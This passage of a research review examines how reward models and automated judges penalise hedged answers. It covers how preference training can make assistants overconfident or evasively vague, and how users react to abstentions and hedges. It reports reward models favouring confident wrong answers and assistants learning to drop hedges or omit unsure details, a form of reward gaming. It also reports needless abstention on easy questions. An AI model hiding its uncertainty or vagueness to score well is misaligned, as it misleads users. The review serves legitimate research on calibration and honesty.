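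The largest difference is that assistants can often search the web. A model that recognises a gap in its knowledge can look up the answer, so a question it declines on the recall test might get a right answer after a short delay. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge but low hallucination rates may suit this kind of work. A model that confidently recalls the wrong fact has less reason to search. If this is right, recall tests overstate how many answers users lose to Carbon's caution when it can search. But these tests don't measure whether a model that declines without a search tool would use one well.

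A model's own knowledge still matters when it can search. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a question about MCP, which in software usually means Model Context Protocol. A model that doesn't know this might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful.

Studies of assistants in everyday use find problems that a recall test would miss. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered news questions. They found that the assistants routinely misrepresented the news, regardless of language or country.

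The British fact-checking charity Full Fact began a similar project on public-interest questions in 2026. For its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. They marked by hand the responses to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. The criteria were factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Transparency included whether the chatbot expressed uncertainty and acknowledged its limitations.

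Many of the chatbots' answers were accurate and reliable, and none repeated the main false claims surrounding the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated information as current, and several gave a single answer where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Full Fact calls this a confidence problem. The chatbots often had relevant information but didn't say that it might be old or might not apply where the user lives. A short caveat or a question about where the user lives would have made these answers both more humble and more useful, so abstaining would have been the wrong remedy.

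Asking a chatbot the same question daily also reveals wrong answers that change from one day to the next, which a user who asks only once can't see. A model could in principle detect these errors by comparing several of its own answers before replying, as in Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA experiment. That check wouldn't catch an outdated rule that the chatbot repeats every day.

Full Fact's study used only 22 questions, all chosen for a British audience, so it can't establish how often chatbots are wrong in general. Its finding of inconsistency has some support from the Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, which tested models on questions about UK public services and found that the quality of every model's answers varied widely. Giving the models example answers made their replies shorter but also less accurate, so a short reply didn't mean that a model had left out its guesses.

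## Does training on human preferences punish admissions of uncertainty?

Most requests to an assistant have no answer key, so developers rely on preference training, in which a reward model trained on raters' choices scores the assistant's replies. Most benchmarks automatically give "I don't know" a zero, but in preference training its score depends on how raters react to it and what the reward model learns from those reactions. Most of the research concerns hedged answers, not outright abstentions. It finds that reward models usually give hedged answers lower scores, even when the answer is wrong and the doubt is justified. It is less clear how much of this penalty comes from the raters and how much of it carries over to finished assistants.

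### How a small lean becomes a habit

Reward models usually rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each reply gets a score r, and the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).

When two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Developers train the reward model by adjusting its scores until the formula gives the raters' actual choices as high a probability as possible.

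Suppose raters compare two replies to the Marie Curie question, "1911." and "I think it was 1911, but I'm not sure.", and choose the first 55 times in 100. To match this, the reward model has to score the first reply higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.20.

The developer then trains the assistant to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting version. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for where this process ends. The new probability of each reply is proportional to

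old probability × e^(r/β),

where β sets the size of the penalty for drifting. The table shows what happens to an assistant that originally used the two replies equally often.

| β | Plain reply | Hedged reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 2% |
| 0.02 | 99.996% | 0.004% |

A mild preference among raters can have a large effect on the assistant. With β at 1, the assistant reproduces the raters' split. With β at 0.02, which Lamparth and colleagues used in one of their experiments, it hedges about once in 23,000 replies, even though the raters liked the hedged version almost as much. Real training usually stops before it gets this far. The scale of the scores also matters, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

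If the assistant's best guess were 1908 instead of the correct 1911, and the raters couldn't check it, the plain "1908." would have the same 0.20 advantage over the hedged version. Training would then remove the hedge from wrong answers as well as right ones.

### The early evidence

In 2023, OpenAI measured a drop in GPT-4's calibration after pretraining. This was an early sign of a problem, but it doesn't show which part of the later training caused the drop, and it is weak evidence of how the model words its answers.

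Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, put exam questions to nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families. Most of the prompts asked the models to express their certainty. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" appeared in 20% of the answers and hedges in 14%. The emphatic answers were wrong 47% of the time.

To find out where the emphasis came from, one study compared versions of the same models from different stages of training. The models hedged more often than they used emphasis before preference training, and less often after it. They included three models from the GPT-3 family, where fine-tuning on examples alone had not produced the change.

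In one test, a public reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, scored replies to questions about the capitals of various countries. Each reply was only an opening, such as "I think it's", with no capital given. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings corresponds to a rater choosing the plain one more than 99% of the time.

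The raters' own choices were much less extreme. Zhou and colleagues searched four collections of comparisons used to train this reward model and found hedges in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Since each comparison has one chosen text and one rejected text, raters chose texts with hedges about 47% of the time. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%), so the raters did not favor emphasis in itself. In direct comparisons, they chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones.

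Even this small preference may overstate how much the raters disliked hedging. The texts they compared differed in many ways, and some hedged texts probably lost because they were worse in other ways. For example, a reply that hedges may also contain less information.

### Rewarding a high number

Some assistants can also state their confidence as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked two models, before and after preference training, to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on common-sense questions. The models used a wide range of ratings before the training but kept mostly to the top of the scale after it.

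Researchers suspected that reward models favour confidence, so they attached random confidence ratings to existing replies. They then scored two copies of the same reply, one with a rating of 7 to 10 and the other with a rating of 0 to 3. The reward models consistently favoured the confident copy, whether the reply had originally won or lost its comparison.

Leng and colleagues propose two repairs. One trains the reward model further, so that high confidence raises the score of a reply that won its comparison and lowers the score of one that lost. The other leaves the reward model alone and corrects the reward during training. It deletes the stated confidence from the reply, scores the rest, and compares that score with a running average of recent scores. If s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the assistant receives

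score + 2 × (score − average) × (s − 0.5).

A reply that scores one point above average earns a bonus of 0.8 if the assistant claimed 90% confidence. A reply one point below average loses 0.8 if the assistant claimed 90% confidence but gains 0.8 if it claimed 10%. The assistant therefore does better by stating low confidence in replies likely to score badly. Neither fix requires known correct answers, but both treat a high-scoring reply as correct.

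On the common-sense questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy for Llama3-8B, a small Meta model, was 17 percentage points after ordinary preference training. The gap was 12 points with the retrained reward model and 5 with the corrected reward, while accuracy stayed about the same. But the model became hardly any better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, scoring 0.58 with both ordinary training and the corrected reward on a measure where 0.5 is chance. The corrected reward mainly brought the model's overall confidence closer to its overall accuracy.

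The same results complicate the claim that preference training harms calibration. Leng and colleagues tested Llama3-8B on six sets of questions with two styles of prompt. Ordinary preference training narrowed the gap between stated confidence and accuracy in nine of the twelve comparisons. Accuracy rose in all nine, so the model may have narrowed the gap by getting more answers right, without becoming more modest.

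### What current reward models do with a hedge

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of recent reward models. It tested five open models, including the top model on RewardBench2, a standard ranking, and also retested the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had used. For each question, it compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X", where X was either right or wrong.

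They argue that an unbiased reward model that can do the task should rank the four possible replies in this order:

1. a right answer stated directly
2. a right answer with a hedge
3. a wrong answer with a hedge
4. a wrong answer stated directly

A hedge should therefore cost something when the answer is right and earn something when it is wrong. The sizes of these two effects determine when an assistant gains by hedging. Suppose that a hedge lowers the score of a right answer by b and raises the score of a wrong one by a, and that the assistant's answer is right with probability p. Hedging changes the score by (1 − p)a − pb on average, so it pays when

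p < a/(a + b).

Suppose a hedge raises the score of a wrong answer and lowers the score of a right one. If the gain and the loss are equal, an assistant maximizing its expected score should hedge whenever it is less than 50% confident. If the gain is three times the loss, it should hedge below 75%. But if a hedge lowers the score of wrong answers too, hedging always lowers the expected score, however unsure the assistant is.

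Fein and colleagues found that current reward models are mostly in this last position. The table shows how often a hedged wrong answer scored higher than the same answer without the hedge, as a range across four sets of questions. It also shows how much less often a right answer outscored a wrong one when the right answer was hedged. "After" means after the repair described below.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats direct one, before | After | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged, before (points) | After |
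|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | 27–39% | 44–49% | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2–10% | 50–83% | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3–24% | 60–70% | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 6–63% | 57–80% | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 1–10% | 47–76% | 27.1 | 0.8 |

All five models scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones overall. The one exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong options, where it scored the hedged wrong answer higher 63% of the time. Hedging the right answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. Skywork-Llama-8B, the top-ranked model, did especially badly on school mathematics, where it scored a hedged right answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

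The OpenAssistant model's accuracy fell the least of the five, by 9.4 points, even though it had penalized hedged openings very heavily in the 2024 test. This may be partly because its accuracy on these questions was already low and had less room to fall. But the retest also suggests that scores for openings without answers overstate how much a reward model penalizes hedging in complete replies.

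### Removing the hedging direction

The repair works inside the reward model. A reward model turns each reply into a long list of numbers, called activations, and computes the score from them. Fein and colleagues took the average activations for many hedged answers and subtracted the average for the same answers without the hedge. The result is a direction in the space of activations that represents hedging. If h is the activations for a new reply and p is this direction, scaled to length 1, the repair replaces h with

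h − (p · h)p.

This removes the part of h that lies along the hedging direction, and the model then computes its score from the rest. The method needs no retraining and only a modest number of example questions.

After the repair, hedging the right answer barely affected accuracy, and hedged wrong answers beat direct ones about half the time or more. The models' average accuracy on RewardBench2 stayed at 70.1%, so the repair didn't noticeably harm their general performance.

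The repair did weaken the models' preference for direct over hedged versions of correct answers, which they ought to have. On questions where Skywork-Llama-8B ranked the right answer first, it had favoured the direct version 93–100% of the time, depending on the question set, but after the repair this fell to 59–74%. On questions it got wrong, it now tended to favour the hedged version, except in mathematics, where it was about evenly split. The repaired scores therefore depend partly on whether the reward model can identify the right answer, which is closer to the ideal ordering than a simple bonus for hedging would be.

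A similar experiment with stated confidence gave more mixed results. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured how well the label the reward model scored highest tracked whether the model could identify the correct answer. Removing the directions for these labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. In Skywork-Llama-8B, the directions apparently also carried useful information about whether the answer was right, and a milder version of the intervention left the correlation unchanged.

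### Why vague answers can score well

A model that isn't sure of a detail can leave it out without saying why. If a user asks when Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize, the model could reply that the prize came in the early twentieth century and recognised her outstanding scientific work. This reply is true and sounds confident, but it gives neither the year nor any sign that the model is unsure of it.

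Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, found that reward models tend to favour vague answers. They took 100 questions, mostly about research on language technology, and had a language model write two versions of each answer, one making specific claims and the other making many broad ones. Three people judged each pair by majority vote. Four reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs, and they favoured the vague version much more often than people did. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used as automated judges, also favoured vague answers more than people did.

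This is compatible with the finding that reward models penalise uncertainty, because vagueness and hedging are worded differently. A reward model can learn to associate explicit phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" with rejected replies. A vague answer contains no such phrase and often sounds as confident as a specific one. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters penalise vague statements less because such statements are harder to prove false. An answer that makes many broad claims may also look more thorough than one that makes a few precise ones.

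If both findings hold in training, an unsure assistant learns to leave out details it might get wrong without admitting that it is doing so. This would be worse for the user than a hedge, which offers a possible answer and a reason to check it. It could also mislead anyone measuring hallucinations, because a vaguer model makes fewer checkable errors without knowing more or being more open about its limits.

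The evidence for this is still thin, because none of these studies trained an assistant against the reward models and measured whether it became vaguer. Reward models can also favor replies with the opposite fault. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) made the worse of two replies more concrete, for instance by adding numbers and technical terms, and made the better one less concrete. Several reward models then switched to the worse reply in 15–38% of the cases they had previously judged correctly. The two results are consistent if reward models respond to signs of effort or expertise, which can be many general points or a few impressive details.

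Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct the reward models by writing vague versions of losing replies and training the models to score these below the winning ones. The models' disagreement with people over vagueness fell by 22.8 percentage points, with almost no change in their general accuracy.

### Automated judges

Developers also use language models as judges, both to grade tests and to replace human raters in preference training. A judge that marks down hedged answers can therefore affect which model looks best and what the next model learns.

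*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested how LLM judges respond to phrases that express certainty or doubt, both when scoring a single answer and when choosing between two. All the judges tested, including GPT-4o, tended to mark down answers containing either kind of phrase, but they penalised doubt more than certainty. The OpenAssistant reward model showed a similar pattern, scoring emphatic openings below plain ones and hedged openings lowest.

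Newer judges are less easily swayed by an assertive tone. Zhou, Huang and colleagues started with pairs of replies that people had ranked. They had a language model make the worse reply sound more assertive and the better one less assertive, while keeping the content the same. They then counted how often a judge that had originally agreed with the human ranking changed its verdict.

| Judge or reward model | Correct verdicts that flipped |
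|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 6.3% |
| o4-mini | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.6% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 20.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.3% |
| Prometheus-7B | 68.4% |

Prometheus-7B is a small model trained specifically for judging. Larger general-purpose models did better than such specialists, and models that reason at length before answering were among the most robust. All the judges tested are old by late-2026 standards, so the figures may overstate the problem in today's best judges.

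Skywork-Llama-8B does well here, although hedges lowered its accuracy by 27 points in the test by Fein and colleagues. AllenAI-Llama-8B did slightly better than Skywork-Llama-8B in that test but much worse in this one. The results probably differ because of the material. In Fein and colleagues' short answers, the hedge makes up most of the text, and only one fact separates the right reply from the wrong one. Longer replies give the reward model more evidence of quality, so tone counts for less. Sounding less assertive is also a weaker signal than saying "I'm not entirely sure". A reward model's bias against hedging therefore varies in size, and it is probably worst for short factual answers, where an honest hedge is often most useful.

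### Does the bias reach the assistant?

A biased reward model doesn't necessarily produce an overconfident assistant. Fein and colleagues measured reward models' scores but didn't train assistants with them. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model, against Skywork-Llama-8B, the reward model that had often scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged right one. Training changed neither the assistant's stated confidence nor its accuracy on factual questions.

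This is evidence against biased scores leading directly to overconfidence, at least in short training runs on a small model. But the assistant's stated confidence already averaged about 80%, so it had limited room to rise. And the study measured stated confidence, not how often the assistant used phrases such as "I'm not sure", which the reward model is known to penalise.

Overconfidence did appear when the researchers added a length penalty to stop the assistant from writing overlong replies. The average reply shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (pieces of words), but stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%, while accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Stated confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. Hedges take up space, so a length penalty discourages them, and the reward model already scores replies without them higher.

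Lamparth and colleagues call this "reward bias substitution", where correcting one bias shifts the pressure of training onto another. They prove that tests on a fixed set of replies can't rule it out, because the trained assistant writes different replies from those in the test. They surveyed 30 published repairs and found none that had been tested for its effect on the trained assistant's confidence. The same concern applies to the hedging repair, whose results on RewardBench2 show only that the reward model still ranks existing replies well. An assistant trained with that model might find some other way to earn high scores, such as hedging everything or becoming vague.

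A newer method, *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), corrects several biases at once. It first learns separate corrections for features such as length, confidence and hedging. For each new set of replies, it measures which features most influence the scores and applies the matching corrections, without labels showing which replies are better. It changes only the final step, in which the reward model turns its activations into a score. Across five reward models, average accuracy rose by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points on three benchmarks designed to expose such biases. Assistants trained with a corrected reward model were also less wordy and less sycophantic than those trained with the original. The researchers didn't report whether these assistants hedged more, or whether they hedged on the right questions.

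### How much comes from the raters?

The preference data that Zhou, Hwang and colleagues examined lean only slightly against hedges, but reward models' scores lean strongly against them. This suggests that reward models amplify what they learn from people. Bharadwaj and colleagues found the same pattern for other features. They measured how preferences correlated with length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. The average correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model, so people mildly disliked the features that the reward model scored higher. The researchers think that reward models pick up small imbalances in the training data and use them as shortcuts.

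A reward model can score direct answers above hedged ones almost every time even if human raters only slightly prefer them. On school mathematics, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the direct version of a wrong answer above the hedged version more than 99% of the time. A reward model that perfectly reproduced a 55 to 45 split among raters in favor of direct answers would do much the same. It would score every direct answer 0.20 higher, and a lead of any size wins the comparison. The 22.6-point loss in accuracy is better evidence of a serious problem, because it shows that the penalty for hedging is often larger than the reward for being right.

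It is also unclear what raters would do if they saw two answers that were identical except for a hedge. The 47% figure comes from texts that differed in content, length and style. With everything else equal, raters might choose the direct answer nearly every time, and for a right answer that would be reasonable. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked people to judge closely matched pairs, but for vagueness, not hedging. The same experiment with hedges, on right and wrong answers, would show how much the reward model adds. (How people react to hedges when they are using an assistant, not rating it, is a separate question.)

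The right fix depends on whether the bias against hedging comes mainly from reward models or from raters. If reward models exaggerate a slight bias in the ratings, then removing the hedging direction or adding corrective examples should solve most of the problem. If raters prefer direct wrong answers, training with a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would still produce overconfidence. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues suggest training raters to notice their bias against uncertainty and adding more examples of hedged language to the data.

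Neither change would let a rater recognise a wrong answer, which the ideal ordering requires. A rater who can't tell whether Curie's second prize came in 1908 or 1911 has no reason to score a hedged answer differently depending on which date it gives. Developers could show raters the solution, or rank the four kinds of reply themselves, when the answer is known. For other questions, the reward for a hedge can be no more accurate than the judgment of the person or model scoring it.

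## How do people react when an assistant says it does not know?

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how users react when an assistant admits it does not know. In its online experiment, 599 American adults rated correct answers, hallucinations and abstentions in a single session.

### A wrong answer or none

Each participant put 18 everyday questions, such as whether lawyers may lie for their clients, to a chatbot that looked live but gave scripted replies. For each question, the researchers had GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write a correct two-sentence answer and a believable false one. Abstentions read "I am unable to answer that question" or "I'm unable to answer that question".

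One group saw nine correct answers, nine hallucinations and no abstentions. Two groups saw two abstentions and two saw four, with the remaining replies split evenly between correct and false. In one group of each pair, the assistant gave a reason for abstaining, either that it couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5. The table shows the average ratings.

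| Group | Correct answer | Hallucination | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstentions | 3.78 | 2.97 | – |
| Two abstentions, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Two abstentions, with reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Four abstentions, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Four abstentions, with reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

A hallucination scored 0.7 to 0.8 points below a correct answer. An abstention scored a further 1.1 to 1.8 points below a hallucination.

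Participants could partly tell the false answers from the true ones. On a five-point accuracy scale, they rated correct answers about 3.9 on average and hallucinations about 3.1. But 3.1 is just above the middle of the scale, so most participants were probably unsure whether the false answers were true. They seem to have preferred an answer that might be right to no answer at all.

The study's design probably explains part of the gap. Participants rated how satisfied they were "with the AI's answer", and an abstention doesn't contain one. Current assistants can also easily answer the questions used, such as whether tap water is safe to drink or what happens if you swallow gum, so abstaining was needless and users had good reason to be annoyed. They might rate an abstention higher when the assistant couldn't be expected to know the answer, such as a stranger's birthday.

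People's general attitudes were milder than their ratings. After the session, participants were almost exactly neutral, averaging 3.03 out of 5, on whether they would rather get some answer from an AI system than none. They also rated the assistant as a whole on 13 items, such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness. The assistant that never abstained scored only 0.09 points higher than the ones that did (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.28), so users can dislike each abstention without thinking less of the assistant. Nahar and colleagues cite a similar result from an earlier study by Papenmeier and colleagues, in which people thought a system that withheld uncertain predictions was as competent and trustworthy as one that always gave them.

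### When a reason helps

When two of the 18 replies were abstentions, giving a reason raised satisfaction with them by 0.68 points. With four abstentions, the gain was only 0.18 points and not statistically significant. Even with two explained abstentions, average satisfaction across all 18 replies was slightly lower than with none (3.21 against 3.38).

Nahar and colleagues conclude that giving a reason can excuse an occasional abstention but can't make up for repeated failures to answer. This may be right, but repetition of the reasons themselves could also explain the result. The experiment used only two stock reasons, so participants who saw four abstentions read each reason twice and may have started to see them as boilerplate. Neither reason gave users anything to act on, such as what the conflicting information was or where to look next. A more useful explanation might keep its effect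 for longer.

### People who want closure

Psychologists use the term "need for cognitive closure" for a person's desire for definite answers and dislike of ambiguity. Nahar and colleagues measured it with six statements, such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain." On individual replies, people with high and low scores minded abstentions about equally, though the researchers had expected high scorers to mind them more. The satisfaction gap between answers and abstentions was 1.96 points for people one standard deviation below the average score and 1.93 for people one standard deviation above it.

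People with a high need for closure rated the assistant that never abstained 0.41 points higher overall than the ones that did, while people with a low need showed no significant preference. Those with a high need were also worse at spotting hallucinations. They rated correct answers 0.72 points higher for accuracy than false ones, compared with 0.93 points for people with a low need. If a developer made an assistant abstain less often to please users with a high need for closure, those users would get more false answers and be less likely than others to notice them.

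### Does caution make the other answers more credible?

Participants in this experiment didn't trust an assistant's answers more when it sometimes abstained, even though a model that declines when it is unsure should be more reliable when it does answer. They rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.98 on average when the assistant never abstained and between 3.86 and 3.92 when it did, and the differences weren't significant. They also didn't think that an assistant which sometimes abstained was more confident in the answers it gave.

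Nahar and colleagues take this to mean that users don't automatically see caution as a sign that an assistant can tell what it knows from what it doesn't. But in this study, abstaining more often didn't make the assistant's answers more accurate. Half of them were false in every group, so participants would have been wrong to trust the cautious assistant more. Participants also never learned during the session which answers were false. The result therefore leaves open whether users would come to value an assistant that abstained on the questions it would otherwise get wrong.

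### "I'm not sure, but"

A hedged answer still gives the user an answer to work with. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges with 404 people who answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight, and all of them could look things up elsewhere. For one group, half of the AI's answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another group saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was right.

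| Group | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | Wish to use it (1–5) | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no hedges | 80.9% | 3.95 | 3.25 | 63.9% |
| AI, first-person hedges | 74.8% | 3.66 | 2.91 | 72.8% |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 3.80 | 3.36 | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | – | – | 74.2% |

First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less, trust its answers less and want to use it less, but they also made people more accurate. Impersonal hedges didn't differ significantly from no hedges on any of these measures. Participants' comments suggest the two kinds of hedge had different effects because people who saw first-person hedges more often blamed the AI's limitations (21% against 7%), while those who saw impersonal hedges more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question.

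Published accounts disagree about whether accuracy improved. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, by Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), says the experiment showed that hedges lowered reliance without improving accuracy. That is wrong about the main comparison, in which accuracy rose from 63.9% to 72.8%, a statistically significant increase. The mistake may come from the experiment's second comparison, within the group that saw first-person hedges. People in that group got 75.7% of the hedged questions right and 73.6% of the unhedged ones, a difference that was not significant.

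Together, the two comparisons suggest that hedging some answers made people more careful with all of them. On questions where the AI didn't hedge, people who saw hedges on other questions did about ten points better than people who never saw one, although Kim and colleagues didn't test that difference directly. On the hedged questions, the people who saw hedges reported relying on the AI less and searching the internet more.

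Extra care pays off when the AI is wrong half the time. It would pay less with a better one. In an exploratory analysis, a first-person hedge raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% on questions the AI had got wrong and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% on those it had got right. If the AI is right with probability q, a hedge placed at random then helps on average only when

8.4 × (1 − q) > 3.0 × q,

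which means when q is below about 74%. The figure is rough, because it rests on small differences that the researchers didn't test for significance. But an assistant that is right 95% of the time would probably do its users more harm than good by hedging at random.

People who had no AI did best and finished each question faster, partly because the AI given to the others was right only half the time.

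### What readers infer from the wording

Even a well-placed hedge helps only if readers infer about as much doubt from it as the model has. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues also measured how often people relied on trivia answers introduced by different phrases.

| Phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
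| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

Every figure is a multiple of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, so the 32-point gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" may be partly chance. The drop at the bottom is too large to be explained by chance. "I'm not sure" was among the hedges chat models produced most often. A model could say it when it is 40% confident or 5% confident, and almost nobody would rely on the answer in either case.

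People tend to trust an assistant too much when its messages contain no hedge. Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people in Britain recorded exchanges from a puzzle game, in which a human who couldn't see the board described a piece and GPT-4.1 chose one to place. The model had picked the right piece only about 36% of the time in these exchanges, but participants rated its ordinary messages as sounding 85.5% confident, put its chance of being right at 78%, and accepted wrong moves as often as right ones.

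The researchers then changed the messages while keeping the moves the same. The table shows how often participants accepted the model's choice.

| Message | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79% | 78% |
| With a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| With the description, plus hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| With the description, plus hedges wherever the model was itself uncertain | 60% | 50% |

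Adding about five words of description helped considerably on its own, because people could check the choice against what they had asked for. Adding hedges to wrong moves helped further, but the researchers could only place those hedges because they knew the right piece, and a real assistant doesn't know it.

The version in the last row is the one a developer could actually build, and it did worse than the description alone. On these moves, the model's own uncertainty was no better than chance at separating right choices from wrong ones. Participants still noticed the hedges, and the messages sounded about as doubtful as those with well-placed hedges. For every 100 moves, the hedges led participants to question or undo about 7 more good moves and only 4 more bad ones. People seem quite willing to act on a model's doubt, so it matters a great deal whether that doubt is well placed.

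Readers respond to an answer's detail as well as its tone. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people stated how strongly they believed a claim before and after reading an AI response. The responses varied in confidence and in how many facts, statistics and sources they included. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed people's beliefs most. Highly confident responses also changed how strongly people held their beliefs, but were less likely to make them switch sides. A mild hedge may therefore make a detailed answer more persuasive, whether or not the answer is true.

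Wu and colleagues found that people more often moved away from the AI's position when it responded with low confidence, often because they had misread which side it was on. Heavy hedging can therefore obscure an answer as well as weaken it. But hedging doesn't always reduce satisfaction. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment by Xu and colleagues in which appropriately expressed uncertainty led to higher trust, satisfaction and task performance than either too little confidence or too much.

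### Advice that stops people saying "I don't know"

An assistant that always answers can also affect whether its users admit ignorance. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested this in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, a set of five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants could answer or decline each of six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon. Some could see advice from StepFun's model Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose questions that the model almost always got wrong.

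| Experiment | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: prewritten AI answers on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2: the same, with confidence ratings | 17% | 1% |
| 2: with money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| 3: no confidence ratings | 32% | 2% |
| 3: with money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answers shown automatically | 35% | 1% |
| 4: with money at stake | 39% | 7% |

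When no money was at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with AI got 9.2%. The advice must therefore have replaced some right answers, as well as giving answers to people who had none. The advice also made people far more confident. In the second experiment, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

Participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, which is equivalent to an error penalty of 1. These incentives made participants with access to AI advice ask for it less often and answer more accurately. But they still declined much less often than participants without access, and so lost more money. Based on the published rates, they lost about 6 cents per question on average, compared with about 1 cent for those without access.

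Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But the participants got no feedback, so they didn't know that. Newer models such as GPT-5.5 often answered all but the hardest of these questions correctly, so someone used to a good assistant could reasonably have expected good advice. The experiments do show that a fluent wrong answer can remove people's doubt almost completely, even when they could have declined to answer without penalty.

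None of the experiments included an assistant that hedged or abstained, so they don't show whether a humbler one would have preserved people's own willingness to decline to answer. A tentative guess such as "green?" also counted as an answer, so people may have kept some doubt that the experiments didn't measure.

### What satisfaction ratings would teach a model

Suppose a developer used ratings like those in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues as the reward in training. To compare them with ordinary test scores, set an abstention at 0 and a correct answer at 1. In the group that saw two unexplained abstentions, a hallucination would then be worth

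(2.98 − 1.23)/(3.75 − 1.23) ≈ 0.69.

In the four groups that saw abstentions, satisfaction ratings would give a false answer 0.58 to 0.71 of the credit of a true one, while ordinary grading gives it none. A model trained on these ratings would do better by answering than by abstaining, even when it was certain to be wrong.

Nahar and colleagues agree about the direction of the pressure, but they didn't train a model. Their participants rated single replies, whereas preference training relies on comparisons between replies. Raters who had time to check the facts might also choose differently. Those who couldn't check would be in much the same position as the participants, and a reward model trained on their choices might exaggerate whatever preference they showed.

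Asking for one rating at the end of a session would remove most of the penalty, since participants judged the assistants about equally overall. But the developer couldn't tell from that rating which abstentions were justified.

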